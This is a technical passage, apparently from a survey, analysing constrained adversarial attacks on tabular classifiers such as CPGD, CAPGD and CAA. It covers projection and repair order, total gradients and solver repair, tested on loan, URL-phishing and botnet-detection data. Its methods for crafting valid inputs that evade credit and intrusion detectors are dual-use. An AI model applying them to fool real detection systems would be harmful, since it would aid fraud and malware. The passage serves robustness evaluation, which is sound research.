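Simonetto et al. (2021) apply the projection last in CPGD. Simonetto et al. (2024) restate CPGD with the repair last, as in CAPGD.

The order of repair and projection affects how to read the 2021 result that CPGD found a valid row within the budget for 61.68% of the loans. If projection ran last, every output was within the budget, so the other 38% must have broken a constraint. If repair ran last, some of them may have been valid loans just outside the budget. The published figure counts a loan only when both conditions hold, so it doesn't show which condition the other loans failed.

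The formulas do not establish whether the software repaired a row before or after projecting it. The 2021 experiments extended an existing PGD implementation from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a programmer can insert a repair on either side of the projection. CAPGD has a setting for a final repair, which suggests that repair runs last, but TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation of the released code, does not specify where the projection runs. A user can find out by running the attack without the final check. Valid rows beyond the budget mean that the repair ran last, while rows exactly on the budget's edge with a slightly wrong derived feature suggest that the projection did.

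A real attacker would usually prefer to repair last. In the deployed system that Simonetto and colleagues sketched in 2023, monitoring software quarantines any row that breaks a constraint and returns a rejection. The software can't measure how far a row has moved, because it never receives the original. The budget is a rough proxy for something less precise, such as whether a human reviewer would find the application odd. For measuring robustness, however, the 2023 definition requires a row to satisfy the constraints and stay within the budget, and neither repairing last nor projecting last guarantees both.

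### When the projection keeps a row valid

There is one useful case in which projecting last is safe. The L2 projection onto a budget centred on the original row $x$ returns

$$u = x + \theta\,(z - x) = (1-\theta)\,x + \theta z, \qquad 0 < \theta \le 1,$$

where $z$ is the repaired row. So $u$ lies on the line segment between $x$ and $z$. Let $C$ be a convex set of rows that satisfy some of the constraints. The original row is in $C$ because it is valid, and $z$ is in $C$ because the repair put it there. Because $C$ is convex, it also contains the segment between them, and therefore $u$.

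Shrinking a repaired row's change towards the original row preserves every linear equality and inequality between features, as well as bounds, frozen features and counts that may only rise. Most of CTU-13's relations are linear, so an attack that could repair those would keep them satisfied when it shrinks the change. This holds wherever the attack starts. CAPGD also starts from a random point in the budget, which is usually invalid, but its projection still shrinks towards the original row.

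A rule can also describe a convex set when its formula contains an "or". One example is the URL rule that an "http" requires a slash, where both counts are zero or more. Take the segment between two rows that satisfy the rule. If either end has a slash, every point strictly between the ends has a positive slash count. If neither end has a slash, neither has an "http", so every point between them has zero for both counts.

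Interpolating between two rows does not preserve whole numbers or one-hot categories. For example, the midpoint between 3 and 4 connections is 3.5. Rounding afterwards can break other rules. If the interpolated counts for a URL are 0.6 for "http" and 0.4 for slashes, they round to 1 and 0, which violates a rule that any URL containing "http" must also contain a slash.

### When the projection breaks a rule

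The L∞ projection clips each feature separately, so the result generally leaves the segment between the original row and the repaired one. Suppose three account balances may change only by transfers between them, so that the changes must add up to zero. An attack changes them by (2, −1, −1), and the budget is 1. Clipping gives (1, −1, −1), which adds up to −1. Multiplying the whole change by 0.5 gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), which satisfies both the rule and the budget. An L∞ attack can always shrink the change like this instead of clipping, but this also reduces the changes to features that were already within the limit.

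The L1 projection has the same flaw because it shrinks each feature's change by an equal amount. With an L1 budget of 2, the changes (2, −1, −1), which sum to 0, become (1.33, −0.33, −0.33), which sum to 0.67.

Curved rules fail even under the L2 norm. Let $f = ab$, for instance a total that equals price times quantity, and let an attack move the row $(a, b, f)$ from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 4). Both rows are valid. Halving the move gives (1.5, 1.5, 2.5), but 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. If the attack changed the inputs by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, then shrinking by a factor $\theta$ leaves an error of

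$$\theta\,(1-\theta)\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The error is largest when the projection halves the move, and it is zero if only one input has changed. If a lender fixes a loan's rate and term, the attacker can change only the amount, so the installment is still correct after projecting last. If the attacker can also change the rate, the formula is nonlinear in the changed inputs, and projecting last makes the installment wrong.

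### How recomputation exceeds the budget

Starting again from (1, 1, 1), suppose the attack moves $a$ and $b$ to 1.5 and leaves $f$ alone. The row has moved 0.71, which is inside a budget of 1. Recomputing $f$ gives 2.25, and the distance becomes

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.25^2} \approx 1.44.$$

The overshoot depends on how steep the formula is. If the derived feature changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the inputs move, then recomputing the feature after a projection leaves the row at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1+K^2}$ from the original. In the earlier loan example, $K$ is 0.83, so an attack that uses its whole budget on the amount exceeds the budget by 30%.

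An attack can project onto a smaller budget to leave room for the repair. TabularBench has a "margin for epsilon" setting, which defaults to 0.05 for CAPGD and 0.01 for the combined attack CAA. If the margin reduces the budget by that fraction, it would cover rounding errors but not the installment's repair, which needs a margin of about 23%. The documentation also lists an "adaptive epsilon" option without explaining it, which may handle larger overshoots.

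### Four remedies

#### Discarding the row at the end

The simplest remedy is to let the repair exceed the budget and reject bad rows afterwards. CAA does this with the three tests described earlier. The tests take almost no compute, but rejecting a row wastes all the gradient steps that led to it.

#### Shrinking the change and recomputing

An attack can instead shrink the change in the inputs and recompute the derived features for each size it tries, as FENCE does in its binary search for one family of features. If the attack measures the change from the original row rather than the previous iterate, the search is guaranteed to succeed. At size zero the row is the original, and for a continuous formula the distance grows without jumps, so some size meets the budget.

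For the product example and a budget of 1, the search returns $a = b = 1.363$ and $f = 1.858$. Ten to twenty trials give enough precision, and each one only evaluates the formulas and a distance, without calling the model. The method does not help with integer inputs, which have to jump from one value to the next.

#### Alternating the two operators

Alternation projects the row onto the budget, recomputes the derived features, and repeats until the row satisfies both the budget and the feature dependencies. In the product example, one round is enough. Shrinking the perturbation in (1.5, 1.5, 2.25) to length 1 gives (1.348, 1.348, 1.870), and recomputing lowers $f$ to 1.818, which leaves the row at a distance of 0.95 from the original.

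Other formulas need more rounds. Consider a port whose packets all have the same size, so that the variance and the standard deviation of the sizes are both 0. The attack raises the variance to 1, in scaled units, and the standard deviation must be its square root. With a budget of 1, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Variance | Recomputed standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.414 |
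| 1 | 0.707 | 0.841 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.802 | 1.029 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.791 | 1.009 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.788 | 1.003 |

The row approaches the budget but never gets within it. If the projection uses a budget of 0.99 instead of 1, the row passes after three rounds.

For continuous formulas and an L2 budget, alternating between projection and recomputation cannot diverge, because each projection moves the inputs towards their original values along the same straight line and each recomputation leaves them unchanged. The binary search tries rows along this line too. Alternation usually tests fewer rows but may shrink the change more than necessary, as it did in the product example.

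Rounding to the nearest integer can keep the loop from ending. Suppose one unit of an integer feature is 0.3 in scaled terms, the attack has added two units, and the budget is 0.5. The projection reduces the change to 1.67 units, rounding brings it back to 2, and the loop repeats. Rounding towards the original value instead gives 1 unit, which is within the budget, so the loop ends.

#### Projecting onto the intersection

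The exact version of the problem asks for the nearest row that is both valid and within the budget. For a convex set $C$ of valid rows, the method that combined bounds with an L2 budget carries over with clipping replaced by projection onto $C$:

$$u = P_C\big(x + t\,(z - x)\big), \qquad 0 < t \le 1.$$

Bisection finds the largest $t$ whose result fits the budget. Every trial needs a projection onto $C$, so if that projection is a quadratic program, twenty trials require solving twenty quadratic programs for each row at each step. Dykstra's algorithm can avoid this search by treating the budget as one more convex set.

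Linear equalities are much cheaper. Projecting onto them and then shrinking to the budget already gives the exact answer, but the order matters. Take the zero-sum rule, a change of (3, 0, 0) and an L2 budget of 1:

- Equality first: (2, −1, −1), then (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), at a distance of 1.
- Budget first: (1, 0, 0), then (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), at a distance of 0.82.

Both results are valid, but the second leaves 18% of the budget unused.

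For a curved rule such as $f = ab$, the valid rows do not form a convex set, so the bisection is not guaranteed to work. The nearest valid row may also be a poor choice for the attack. The attack's output was $(a, b, f) = (1.5, 1.5, 1)$, and the nearest valid row to it is about $(1.145, 1.145, 1.310)$. Because the projection also counts distance from the stale value $f = 1$, it undoes 71% of the change in $a$ and $b$.

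| Remedy | Row in the product example | Distance | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard at the end | (1.5, 1.5, 2.25), rejected | 1.44 | none |
| Shrink and recompute | (1.363, 1.363, 1.858) | 1.00 | 10–20 recomputations |
| Alternate | (1.348, 1.348, 1.818) | 0.95 | one recomputation per round |
| Nearest valid row within the budget | (1.145, 1.145, 1.310) | 0.37 | an optimisation problem |

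For formulas like this one, shrinking and recomputing seems the best default because it keeps the most change in the inputs and needs no solver. For linear rules, projecting onto the rules and then shrinking is simpler and exact when the rules are equalities.

### How the final check affects robust accuracy

Rows discarded for exceeding the budget count as failed attacks. If an attack fools the model on 30 of 100 rows but exceeds the budget on 12 of those 30, the reported robust accuracy may be up to 12 points too high. The size of the error depends on how many of the 12 rows would still have fooled the model after a slightly smaller change.

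The way CAPGD chooses which row to store can make this worse. The algorithm as printed by Simonetto and colleagues keeps the row with the highest loss so far. That loss includes the constraint penalties but no penalty for distance. The next iteration projects an overshooting row back into the budget but leaves the stored copy unchanged. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the fourth iteration produces a valid row that fools the model at a distance of 0.48, and the seventh produces one with a higher loss at 0.53. The algorithm returns the row from the seventh iteration, and the final check rejects it, although the attack had already succeeded. Testing every iterate and storing the best row that passes would prevent this and add one check per iteration.

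CAA passes a rejected row to the genetic algorithm MOEVA, which includes distance among its objectives and so doesn't depend on the order of repair and projection. For the TabTransformer network on LCLD, robust accuracy was 27.1% under CAPGD and 7.9% under CAA, while running time rose from 5 to 83 seconds. Simonetto and colleagues don't report how many of CAPGD's failures were valid rows that exceeded the budget, so the share of this gap that comes from overshooting is unknown. A table of failures by cause (invalid, too far, or still classified correctly) would show that share.

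Attacks also miss rows for reasons other than the final check. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAA's budget $\epsilon$ from 1 to 5 on LCLD, robust accuracy rose for four of the five networks, from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. A larger budget only adds allowed rows, so a perfect attack would never do worse. The distance test is an unlikely cause, since two rows with 47 features between 0 and 1 can be at most 6.86 apart. CAPGD's first step is twice as long as the budget, so at $\epsilon = 5$ it probably moved rows far outside the valid region. An evaluator can guard against this by running the attack at several budgets and counting a row as broken at $\epsilon$ if the attack broke it at any smaller budget.

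*TabularBench* uses CAA to compare more than 200 models, and overshooting may not affect them all equally. Attacks on a model that relies heavily on loan amount and installment tend to make the changes that recomputation pushes over the budget, so that model could rank as more robust than one that relies on features without formulas.

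## How repair affects the attack's progress

A repaired row can satisfy every constraint, stay within the budget and still have a lower loss than the row the step started from. The gradient step raises the loss, but the repair then changes the row without taking the loss into account. After a small step, projection onto a convex set preserves at least part of the increase. Overwriting a derived feature can leave the loss lower than before the step.

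### Why a projected step still raises the loss

Let $x$ be a valid row in a convex set $C$ and $g$ the gradient of the loss there. The step leads to $z = x + \alpha g$, and the projection returns $u = P_C(z)$. Because $C$ is convex, it contains the whole segment from $u$ to $x$. No point on that segment is closer to $z$ than $u$, so the angle at $u$ between the directions to $z$ and to $x$ is at least 90 degrees:

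$$(z-u)\cdot(x-u) \le 0 .$$

Substituting $z = x + \alpha g$ and rearranging gives

$$g\cdot(u-x) \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert u-x\rVert^2}{\alpha} .$$

The left side is the change in the loss to first order, which is the change the gradient predicts for a small move. It is positive unless the projection returns the row to $x$, which happens only if no valid move from $x$ raises the loss to first order.

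The actual change in the loss also depends on its curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the loss rises by at least $(1/\alpha - M/2)\lVert u-x\rVert^2$, so any step size $\alpha$ below $2/M$ increases the loss whenever $u \neq x$.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the valid rows do not form a convex set. Since $x$ is valid, $u$ is at least as close to $z$ as $x$ is, which gives the same inequality with the right side halved. The guarantee is less useful for integer and categorical features, because neighbouring valid values are far apart and the gradient may give a poor estimate of the loss over that distance.

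The argument requires a valid starting row, and CAPGD's random start usually isn't valid. It also requires the step to follow the gradient, which a sign step does not. For example, the loss $a + 10f$ has gradient (1, 10). If $f$ must fall by half a unit whenever $a$ rises by one, projecting the gradient onto the direction this rule allows gives (−3.2, 1.6), which raises the loss by 12.8. Projecting the sign step (1, 1) gives (0.4, −0.2), which lowers the loss by 1.6.

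Clipping to bounds remains safe after a sign step because it treats each feature separately and never reverses a feature's move. L2 steps are also safe because they keep the gradient's direction. The 2023 formula by Simonetto and colleagues contains a sign function, but for the L2 norm they define it as the gradient divided by its length.

### How overwriting can reverse a step

Suppose the loss is $2a - 3f$ and the derived feature $f$ must equal $a$. The gradient is (2, −3), so the attack raises $a$ and lowers $f$. Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, the outcome depends on the repair:

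| | $a$ | $f$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After the gradient step | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Then overwrite $f$ with $a$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Or project onto $f = a$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

On valid rows the loss is $-a$, so the attack should lower $a$. The gradient entry for $a$ is positive because it is computed with $f$ held fixed. Overwriting keeps the resulting wrong step in $a$ and recomputes $f$ to match. Projection combines the two entries, and the one larger in magnitude, −3, determines the direction.

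Shorter steps do not help, because overwriting lowers the loss at every step size. CAPGD halves its step when the loss stops rising, so in this example it would only take smaller steps that still lower the loss.

In general, write $u$ for the inputs that the attacker controls and $f = \psi(u)$ for the derived features. After a gradient step of size $\alpha$ and a recomputation of $f$, the first-order change in the loss is

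$$\alpha\left(\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\right\rVert^2 + \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial u}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\right).$$

The first term is the direct gain from moving the inputs and is never negative. The second is the effect through the derived features. The step sets the attack back when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

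Training does little to prevent a model from putting opposite signs on linked features. The functions $2a - 3f$, $10a - 11f$ and $-0.5a - 0.5f$ are equal on every row with $f = a$, so training only on valid rows does not distinguish between them, except that any pressure towards small parameters favours the last.

Overwriting moves the attack in the right direction for $-0.5a - 0.5f$ and the wrong direction for the other two. The same attack could therefore give different robust accuracies for two models that make identical predictions on all valid rows and so have identical true robustness.

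### The total gradient

The remedy is to include the effect on derived features in the gradient of the inputs:

$$G = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} + \left(\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} .$$

This is the total gradient, obtained by applying the chain rule to $L(u, \psi(u))$. In the example it is $2 - 3 = -1$. With a step size of 0.1, $a$ falls to 0.9, the recomputed $f$ is also 0.9, and the loss rises from −1 to −0.9. To first order, a step along $G$ followed by recomputation changes the loss by $\alpha\lVert G\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative.

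The loan from earlier sections works the same way. In scaled units, the installment rises by 0.83 for each unit of loan amount. If the gradient is 2 for the amount and −3 for the installment, the total gradient for the amount is $2 - 3 \times 0.83 = -0.49$. The attack should therefore reduce the loan amount, although the ordinary gradient favors increasing it.

An attack does not need to derive $G$ by hand. It can compute the derived features inside the forward pass, the calculation that leads from the row to the loss:

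1. Store only the inputs $u$ as the variables that the attack changes.
2. Undo the scaling, compute each derived feature in order, and scale the results again.
3. Join the inputs and the derived features into one row and feed it to the model.
4. Let automatic differentiation carry the gradient from the loss back to $u$.

The software then applies the chain rule, including where one formula depends on another. Every row that the model receives satisfies the formulas, so the attack needs no penalty to enforce them. The extra computation is small compared with the model's own.

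When a repair formula's denominator is zero, a fallback value can replace the result, but many libraries still differentiate the unused division. They multiply its infinite derivative by zero, which gives an undefined value (NaN) that spreads through the whole gradient. Replacing the zero denominator with a nonzero value before dividing avoids this.

#### Total gradient and projected gradient

The total gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest per unit of change in the inputs, but the budget measures change in the whole row, including derived features. Suppose $f = 3u_1$, no formula uses a second input $u_2$, and the total gradient is (1, 1). Following it moves both inputs equally and raises the loss by 0.60 per unit of row distance, because each unit of $u_1$ also moves $f$ by 3. Moving $u_1$ by only 0.1 for each unit of $u_2$ raises the loss by 1.05 per unit of row distance.

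The best direction for an L2 budget is

$$(I + J^\top J)^{-1}G, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial u},$$

which is also the change in the inputs that results from projecting the full gradient onto the formulas. In the first example $J = 1$, so projection moves $a$ by half as much as the total gradient does, as the values 0.95 and 0.9 show. Both directions raise the loss. The correction matters most when a few inputs drive steep formulas.

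#### Differentiating through a solver

If the repair is a projection, an attack can also apply it inside the forward pass. For linear equalities $Ax = b$, the derivative of the projection is the fixed matrix $I - A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A$, and multiplying the ordinary gradient by this matrix gives the projected gradient.

A projection that needs an iterative solver has no such formula, but its solution satisfies a set of equations known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions must still hold when the solver's input changes slightly, so differentiating them gives a linear system for the derivative of the solution. *Differentiable Fairness Layers* (2026), a paper on neural networks with built-in fairness rules, describes this as the way to obtain gradients through layers that solve an optimisation problem, and notes that efficient implementations exist.

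Some methods deliberately replace the exact derivative. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2025) built ProjNet, a neural network for graphs whose outputs must satisfy constraints that depend on the input. It projects with a variant of Dykstra's algorithm and trains with a surrogate gradient. They describe the surrogate as needing little computation and being better suited to optimisation.

### Repairs with no useful derivative

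The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. An attack that differentiates through rounding therefore gets a zero gradient for every integer feature and never changes those features. Repairing a one-hot category by setting its largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 causes the same problem.

The straight-through approximation rounds in the forward pass and treats the derivative of rounding as 1 in the backward pass. The attack feeds the model $v + \mathrm{stop}(\mathrm{round}(v) - v)$, where $v$ is the stored value and $\mathrm{stop}$ marks its argument as a constant for differentiation. The sum equals the rounded value, but its derivative with respect to $v$ is 1. This is the accumulating method described earlier for integers, written as a gradient rule.

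The approximation combines easily with derived features. Say a port's stored connection count is 15.4, the model receives 15, and the port carries 3,000 bytes in total. The average is 200 bytes per connection, and each extra connection lowers it by about 13.3 bytes. If the gradient is −0.2 for the count and −0.03 for the average, the total gradient for the count is

$$-0.2 + (-13.3)(-0.03) = 0.2 .$$

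The attack should add connections. If the gradient left out the connection count's effect on the average, it would point toward removing connections, which the rules for botnet traffic forbid, so the count would never change.

Straight-through gradients can point the wrong way when the loss peaks between two whole numbers. For a loss of $-(k - 3.3)^2$, the slope at $k = 3$ is 0.6, which pushes the attack toward 4, but moving to 4 lowers the loss from −0.09 to −0.49. With a step size of 0.5, the unrounded value goes from 3 to 3.3, 3.6 and 2.9, and the model receives 3, 3, 4 and 3. The attack keeps moving between 3 and 4, so it has to store the best row it has seen.

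When an attack clips a feature in the forward pass, the derivative is 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside, so a stored value that has moved past a bound gets no gradient to bring it back. The attack can avoid this by clipping the stored value after each update instead, because that step needs no derivative. Freezing features belongs outside the forward pass for the same reason.

An attack that overwrites derived features and then takes the ordinary gradient at the repaired row also uses a straight-through approximation, because it treats the derivative of the repair as the identity. This is reasonable for rounding, since the rounded value follows the stored value on average. The approximation is much worse for a formula, because the repaired $f$ depends on the inputs through $\psi$ and not on the old $f$, while the identity treats it as depending only on the old $f$.

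### Whether published attacks differentiate through repair

The main gradient attacks for related features do not appear to differentiate through their repairs. In the formula for CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues take the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties and apply the repair afterwards. CPGD does the same. The TabularBench documentation fits this reading, since its repair example uses NumPy, which does not track derivatives, while the penalties run in PyTorch, which does.

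FENCE and ConAML do not use the total gradient either, which is why both can move a feature the wrong way.

Penalties can partly make up for a missing total gradient, but only while a constraint is violated. In the example, an attack without repair would let $f$ fall below $a$. The penalty $\lvert f - a\rvert$ then adds (−1, 1) to the gradient, making it (1, −2), which still raises $a$. With a weight of 3 on the penalty, the gradient would be (−1, 0), the total gradient. But if the attack repairs $f$ at every step, the equality holds each time the gradient is computed, so the penalty adds nothing and the gradient stays at (2, −3).

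Nishad and colleagues use multipliers that do not disappear at valid rows. For a rule $g(x) \le b$, their objective contributes the gradient

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(g(x) - b)\big)\,\nabla g(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the rule's multiplier and $\rho$ the weight of a squared penalty. The attack moves against this gradient. If $\lambda$ is positive, the push continues even when the row exactly meets the limit.

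In the example, the rule $a \le f$ with a multiplier of 3 adds (−3, 3) to (2, −3), giving (−1, 0). The method needs many iterations to learn a number that the chain rule gives in one backward pass, but it also works for rules that cannot be solved for a single feature with a formula.

### What momentum and best-loss tracking receive

If $z$ is the row after CAPGD's gradient step and budget projection, the next row is

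$$x^{k+1} = R_\Omega\Big(\Pi_S\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

The last term is the momentum, a quarter of the previous move. In the 2023 preprint and the first 2024 version, Simonetto and colleagues write that move as $x^k - x^{k+1}$, which includes $x^{k+1}$, the row being computed. The final 2024 version has the formula above.

If the attack repairs each row, the momentum is the difference between two repaired rows. For a linear formula, that difference also satisfies the formula. A derived feature's momentum then reflects the changes to its inputs rather than its own gradient. Without repair, the momentum carries a quarter of the previous invalid change into the next step.

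The gradient entry of a derived feature also uses up budget, because CAPGD projects before it overwrites the feature. With the gradient (2, −3) and a budget of 0.5, projecting a long step from the original row leaves a change of (0.277, −0.416). Overwriting $f$ makes the change (0.277, 0.277), a distance of 0.392, so 22% of the budget goes unused. Masking the derived feature's gradient would avoid this but could push the repaired row over the budget.

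#### The unrepaired first row

CAPGD does not repair its first new row. Simonetto and colleagues' published algorithm still compares that row with the starting row and stores whichever has the higher loss minus penalties.

The example shows what can go wrong. With a budget of 0.5, CAPGD's first step leads from (1, 1) to (1.277, 0.584) after projection:

| Row | Model's loss | Penalty | Stored score |
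|---|---|---|---|
| Original row (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| First new row, unrepaired | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Best valid row within the budget (0.646, 0.646) | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |

The algorithm stores the unrepaired row, and no valid row can replace it. If the attack ends without another repair, it returns an invalid row. If it repairs the row at the end, it returns (1.277, 1.277), where the loss is −1.28, lower than at the start.

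How often this happens on real data depends on the units of the penalty. The installment formula needs original units, so an installment that is off by 40 dollars probably adds a penalty of about 40. The model's loss is far smaller. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value of 5 means that the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.7%. A row with that installment error would never be stored. However, a ratio that is off by 0.02 adds a penalty of only 0.02, so an invalid row of that kind could easily be stored.

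In the 2023 version, the attack also went back to its best row whenever it halved the step, so an unrepaired best row would have become the next starting point. The algorithm printed in 2024 only halves the step. The remedy for both versions is the same as for overshooting rows. The attack should store only rows that pass the final check.

### Evidence from the CAPGD ablation

Only one experiment has directly measured how repair affects an attack's progress. In an ablation that removed one component at a time, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD with and without the repair at each iteration, using 10 iterations and an L2 budget of 0.5 on all four benchmark datasets.

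The attacks targeted five kinds of neural network. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network give a feature more weight in some rows than in others. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first trains on rows without labels. Each table cell gives robust accuracy with repair at every step, then without it, averaged over five random seeds. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

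| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 27.1 / 38.3 | 0.2 / 5.3 | 2.6 / 17.9 | 55.5 / 59.4 | 6.3 / 30.4 |
| URL | 10.9 / 10.9 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 56.3 / 56.3 | 72.6 / 72.6 | 19.3 / 19.2 |
| WiDS | 48.0 / 48.2 | 61.8 / 61.8 | 51.4 / 51.4 | 65.1 / 65.1 | 10.2 / 10.1 |
| CTU-13 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.8 / 97.8 | 95.1 / 95.1 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 96.1 / 96.1 |

On LCLD, removing the repair weakened CAPGD on every network, by 3.9 to 24.1 points. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.9 points, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. On URL and WiDS, the largest difference is 0.2 points, which is within the intervals. On CTU-13, where gradient attacks generally fail because of the constraints, no variant of CAPGD fooled any network.

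#### Whether the formulas explain the pattern

If only LCLD has formulas that the repair can recompute, the pattern follows. The dataset descriptions mostly support this:

- LCLD has the installment formula.
- The URL rules that Simonetto and colleagues describe are inequalities and if-then rules, which the repair leaves alone.
- CTU-13 has two equalities, one for sent packets and one for received packets. Each involves 90 features and sets one sum equal to another, so there is no single feature to overwrite. The remaining 358 rules are inequalities.
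- For WiDS, the paper does not list the forms of the relations.

The WiDS result is therefore more a prediction than a confirmation. If all the WiDS rules are inequalities, such as a minimum that may not exceed a maximum, the repair changes nothing, which explains the matching numbers. An equality with one feature on the left would be harder to reconcile with those numbers.

#### Whether the ablated attack still repairs at the end

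The ablated version of CAPGD probably still repaired its final row. Simonetto and colleagues describe it as CAPGD without repair "at each iteration", and in TabularBench users get this variant by turning off the per-iteration repair and leaving the final repair on.

Without repair at each step, the attack still lowered RLN's accuracy on LCLD from 68.3% to 5.3%, so it produced valid rows for 63 of every 100 loans. Simonetto and colleagues note that optimisation alone does not reach exact equality. This is because the gradient of an absolute value has the same size however small the gap is. If the penalty dominates and the step length is 0.2, a gap of 0.05 between two features becomes −0.233, then 0.05 again. This many valid rows would therefore be surprising without a final repair, unless the attack rarely changed the formulas' inputs or the validity check was very tolerant.

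The ablation appears to compare repair at every step with repair only at the end. Late repair still kept 61% to 93% of CAPGD's successes on LCLD, depending on the network.

Two effects probably account for the rest. With repair at each step, the model receives the values it will be evaluated on, so the gradients of all the other features are correct for the final row. The equality penalties also become zero, so the whole step goes toward raising the model's loss.

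#### How repair compares with other components

The same experiment removed three other components of CAPGD: the start from the original row, the start from a random row, and the adaptive step size. The LCLD results were:

| Network | Before attack | Full CAPGD | No repair | No original start | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
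| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

For RLN and VIME, the repair mattered more than any other component. For the other three networks it came second.

Simonetto and colleagues also counted successes row by row, pooled over all datasets and networks. Of the rows that at least one of the two attacks broke, full CAPGD broke 99% and the version without step-by-step repair broke 93%, so only the full attack broke about 7% and only the ablated one broke 1%. The 1% may be due to chance, or may include rows that the repair's overwriting pushed in the wrong direction. The pool includes three datasets on which the repair makes no difference, so the 7% understates the repair's benefit on datasets with formulas.

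Comparing CPGD with CAPGD shows little about the effect of repair. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues report that CPGD lowered accuracy on LCLD to 13.7% for VIME and 58.4% for TabTransformer. In the 2024 paper, CPGD did not fool either network on any loan. Repair cannot fully explain the difference between the papers, because CPGD's result for RLN on URL also changed, from 21.7% to 92.8%, and the repair has nothing to overwrite under the URL rules.

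#### What the total gradient might add

The ablation shows that overwriting at each step helps the attack more than it hurts on LCLD. Because every variant used the ordinary gradient, the ablation can't measure how much the wrong-direction problem weakens the attack. Running CAPGD with the formulas inside the forward pass would measure that.

A better gradient would probably help little on RLN and VIME, where CAPGD already leaves only 0.2% and 2.6% of rows correctly classified. TabTransformer is the better test because CAPGD leaves 27.1% of rows correctly classified, while the genetic algorithm MOEVA leaves 10.7%. CAPGD is therefore missing valid rows that fool the network. On STG, both attacks leave about 55%, so a better gradient may find little more.

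An attack can sometimes do better if it does not enforce the perturbation budget at every step. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* tests an attack on image classifiers that loosens the budget during the search. Across 105 robust models, it outperformed AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks from which CAPGD borrows its step-size rule. It also cut the time for forward passes by a factor of 38.3 and for backward passes by a factor of 15.9.

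The LCLD ablation suggests the opposite for formulas. Returning a row to the budget shrinks all its changes together, whereas repairing an installment can greatly change a single feature that the model may weigh heavily. An attack that computes derived features in the forward pass could combine the two ideas by loosening the budget during the search while every row still satisfies the formulas.

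## Calling a solver after the attack

An attack can also leave all repair until the end. It runs PGD without regard to the relations between features and passes the result $z$ to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The solver looks for the valid row nearest to $z$ within the budget around the original row $x$:

$$\min_u \lVert u - z\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \models \Omega, \quad \lVert u - x\rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

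Calling a solver after the attack is easy to set up because the attack itself doesn't change. The drawback is that no gradient step follows the repair, as with rounding only at the end.

### PGD followed by Gurobi

Simonetto and colleagues tried this combination in 2021, before they settled on CPGD. They attacked neural networks trained on LCLD and CTU-13 with PGD and gave each output to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. The test covered 4,000 bad loans and 389 botnet rows. They compared the result with plain PGD, CPGD and MoEvA2, their 2021 version of the genetic algorithm MOEVA. Each cell gives a percentage of the attacked rows:

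| Dataset | Attack | Valid and within budget | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| LCLD | PGD, then Gurobi | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| LCLD | CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then Gurobi | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | CPGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The combination failed differently on the two datasets. On LCLD, Gurobi returned a valid row for only about 97 of the 4,000 loans. Simonetto and colleagues explain that the solver often found no optimal solution within the budget. A valid row always existed, because the original loan satisfies the constraints at distance zero. More likely, the non-linear formulas were too hard for Gurobi to solve within the budget, or it rejected even the original loan because lenders round installments to cents.

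On CTU-13, Gurobi repaired every row, but none of the repaired rows still fooled the network. Valid rows that fool the network did exist within the budget, since MoEvA2 found one for each of the 389 originals. MoEvA2 starts from copies of the original row and scores each candidate on the model's output, the distance and the constraint penalties, whereas Gurobi's objective contained only the distance.

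Simonetto and colleagues concluded that a gradient attack has to handle constraints while it computes the perturbation. Their test supports this for PGD that ignores relations entirely, but a better attack before the solver, or a better use of the solver, might still work.

### Why the nearest valid row can lose the misclassification

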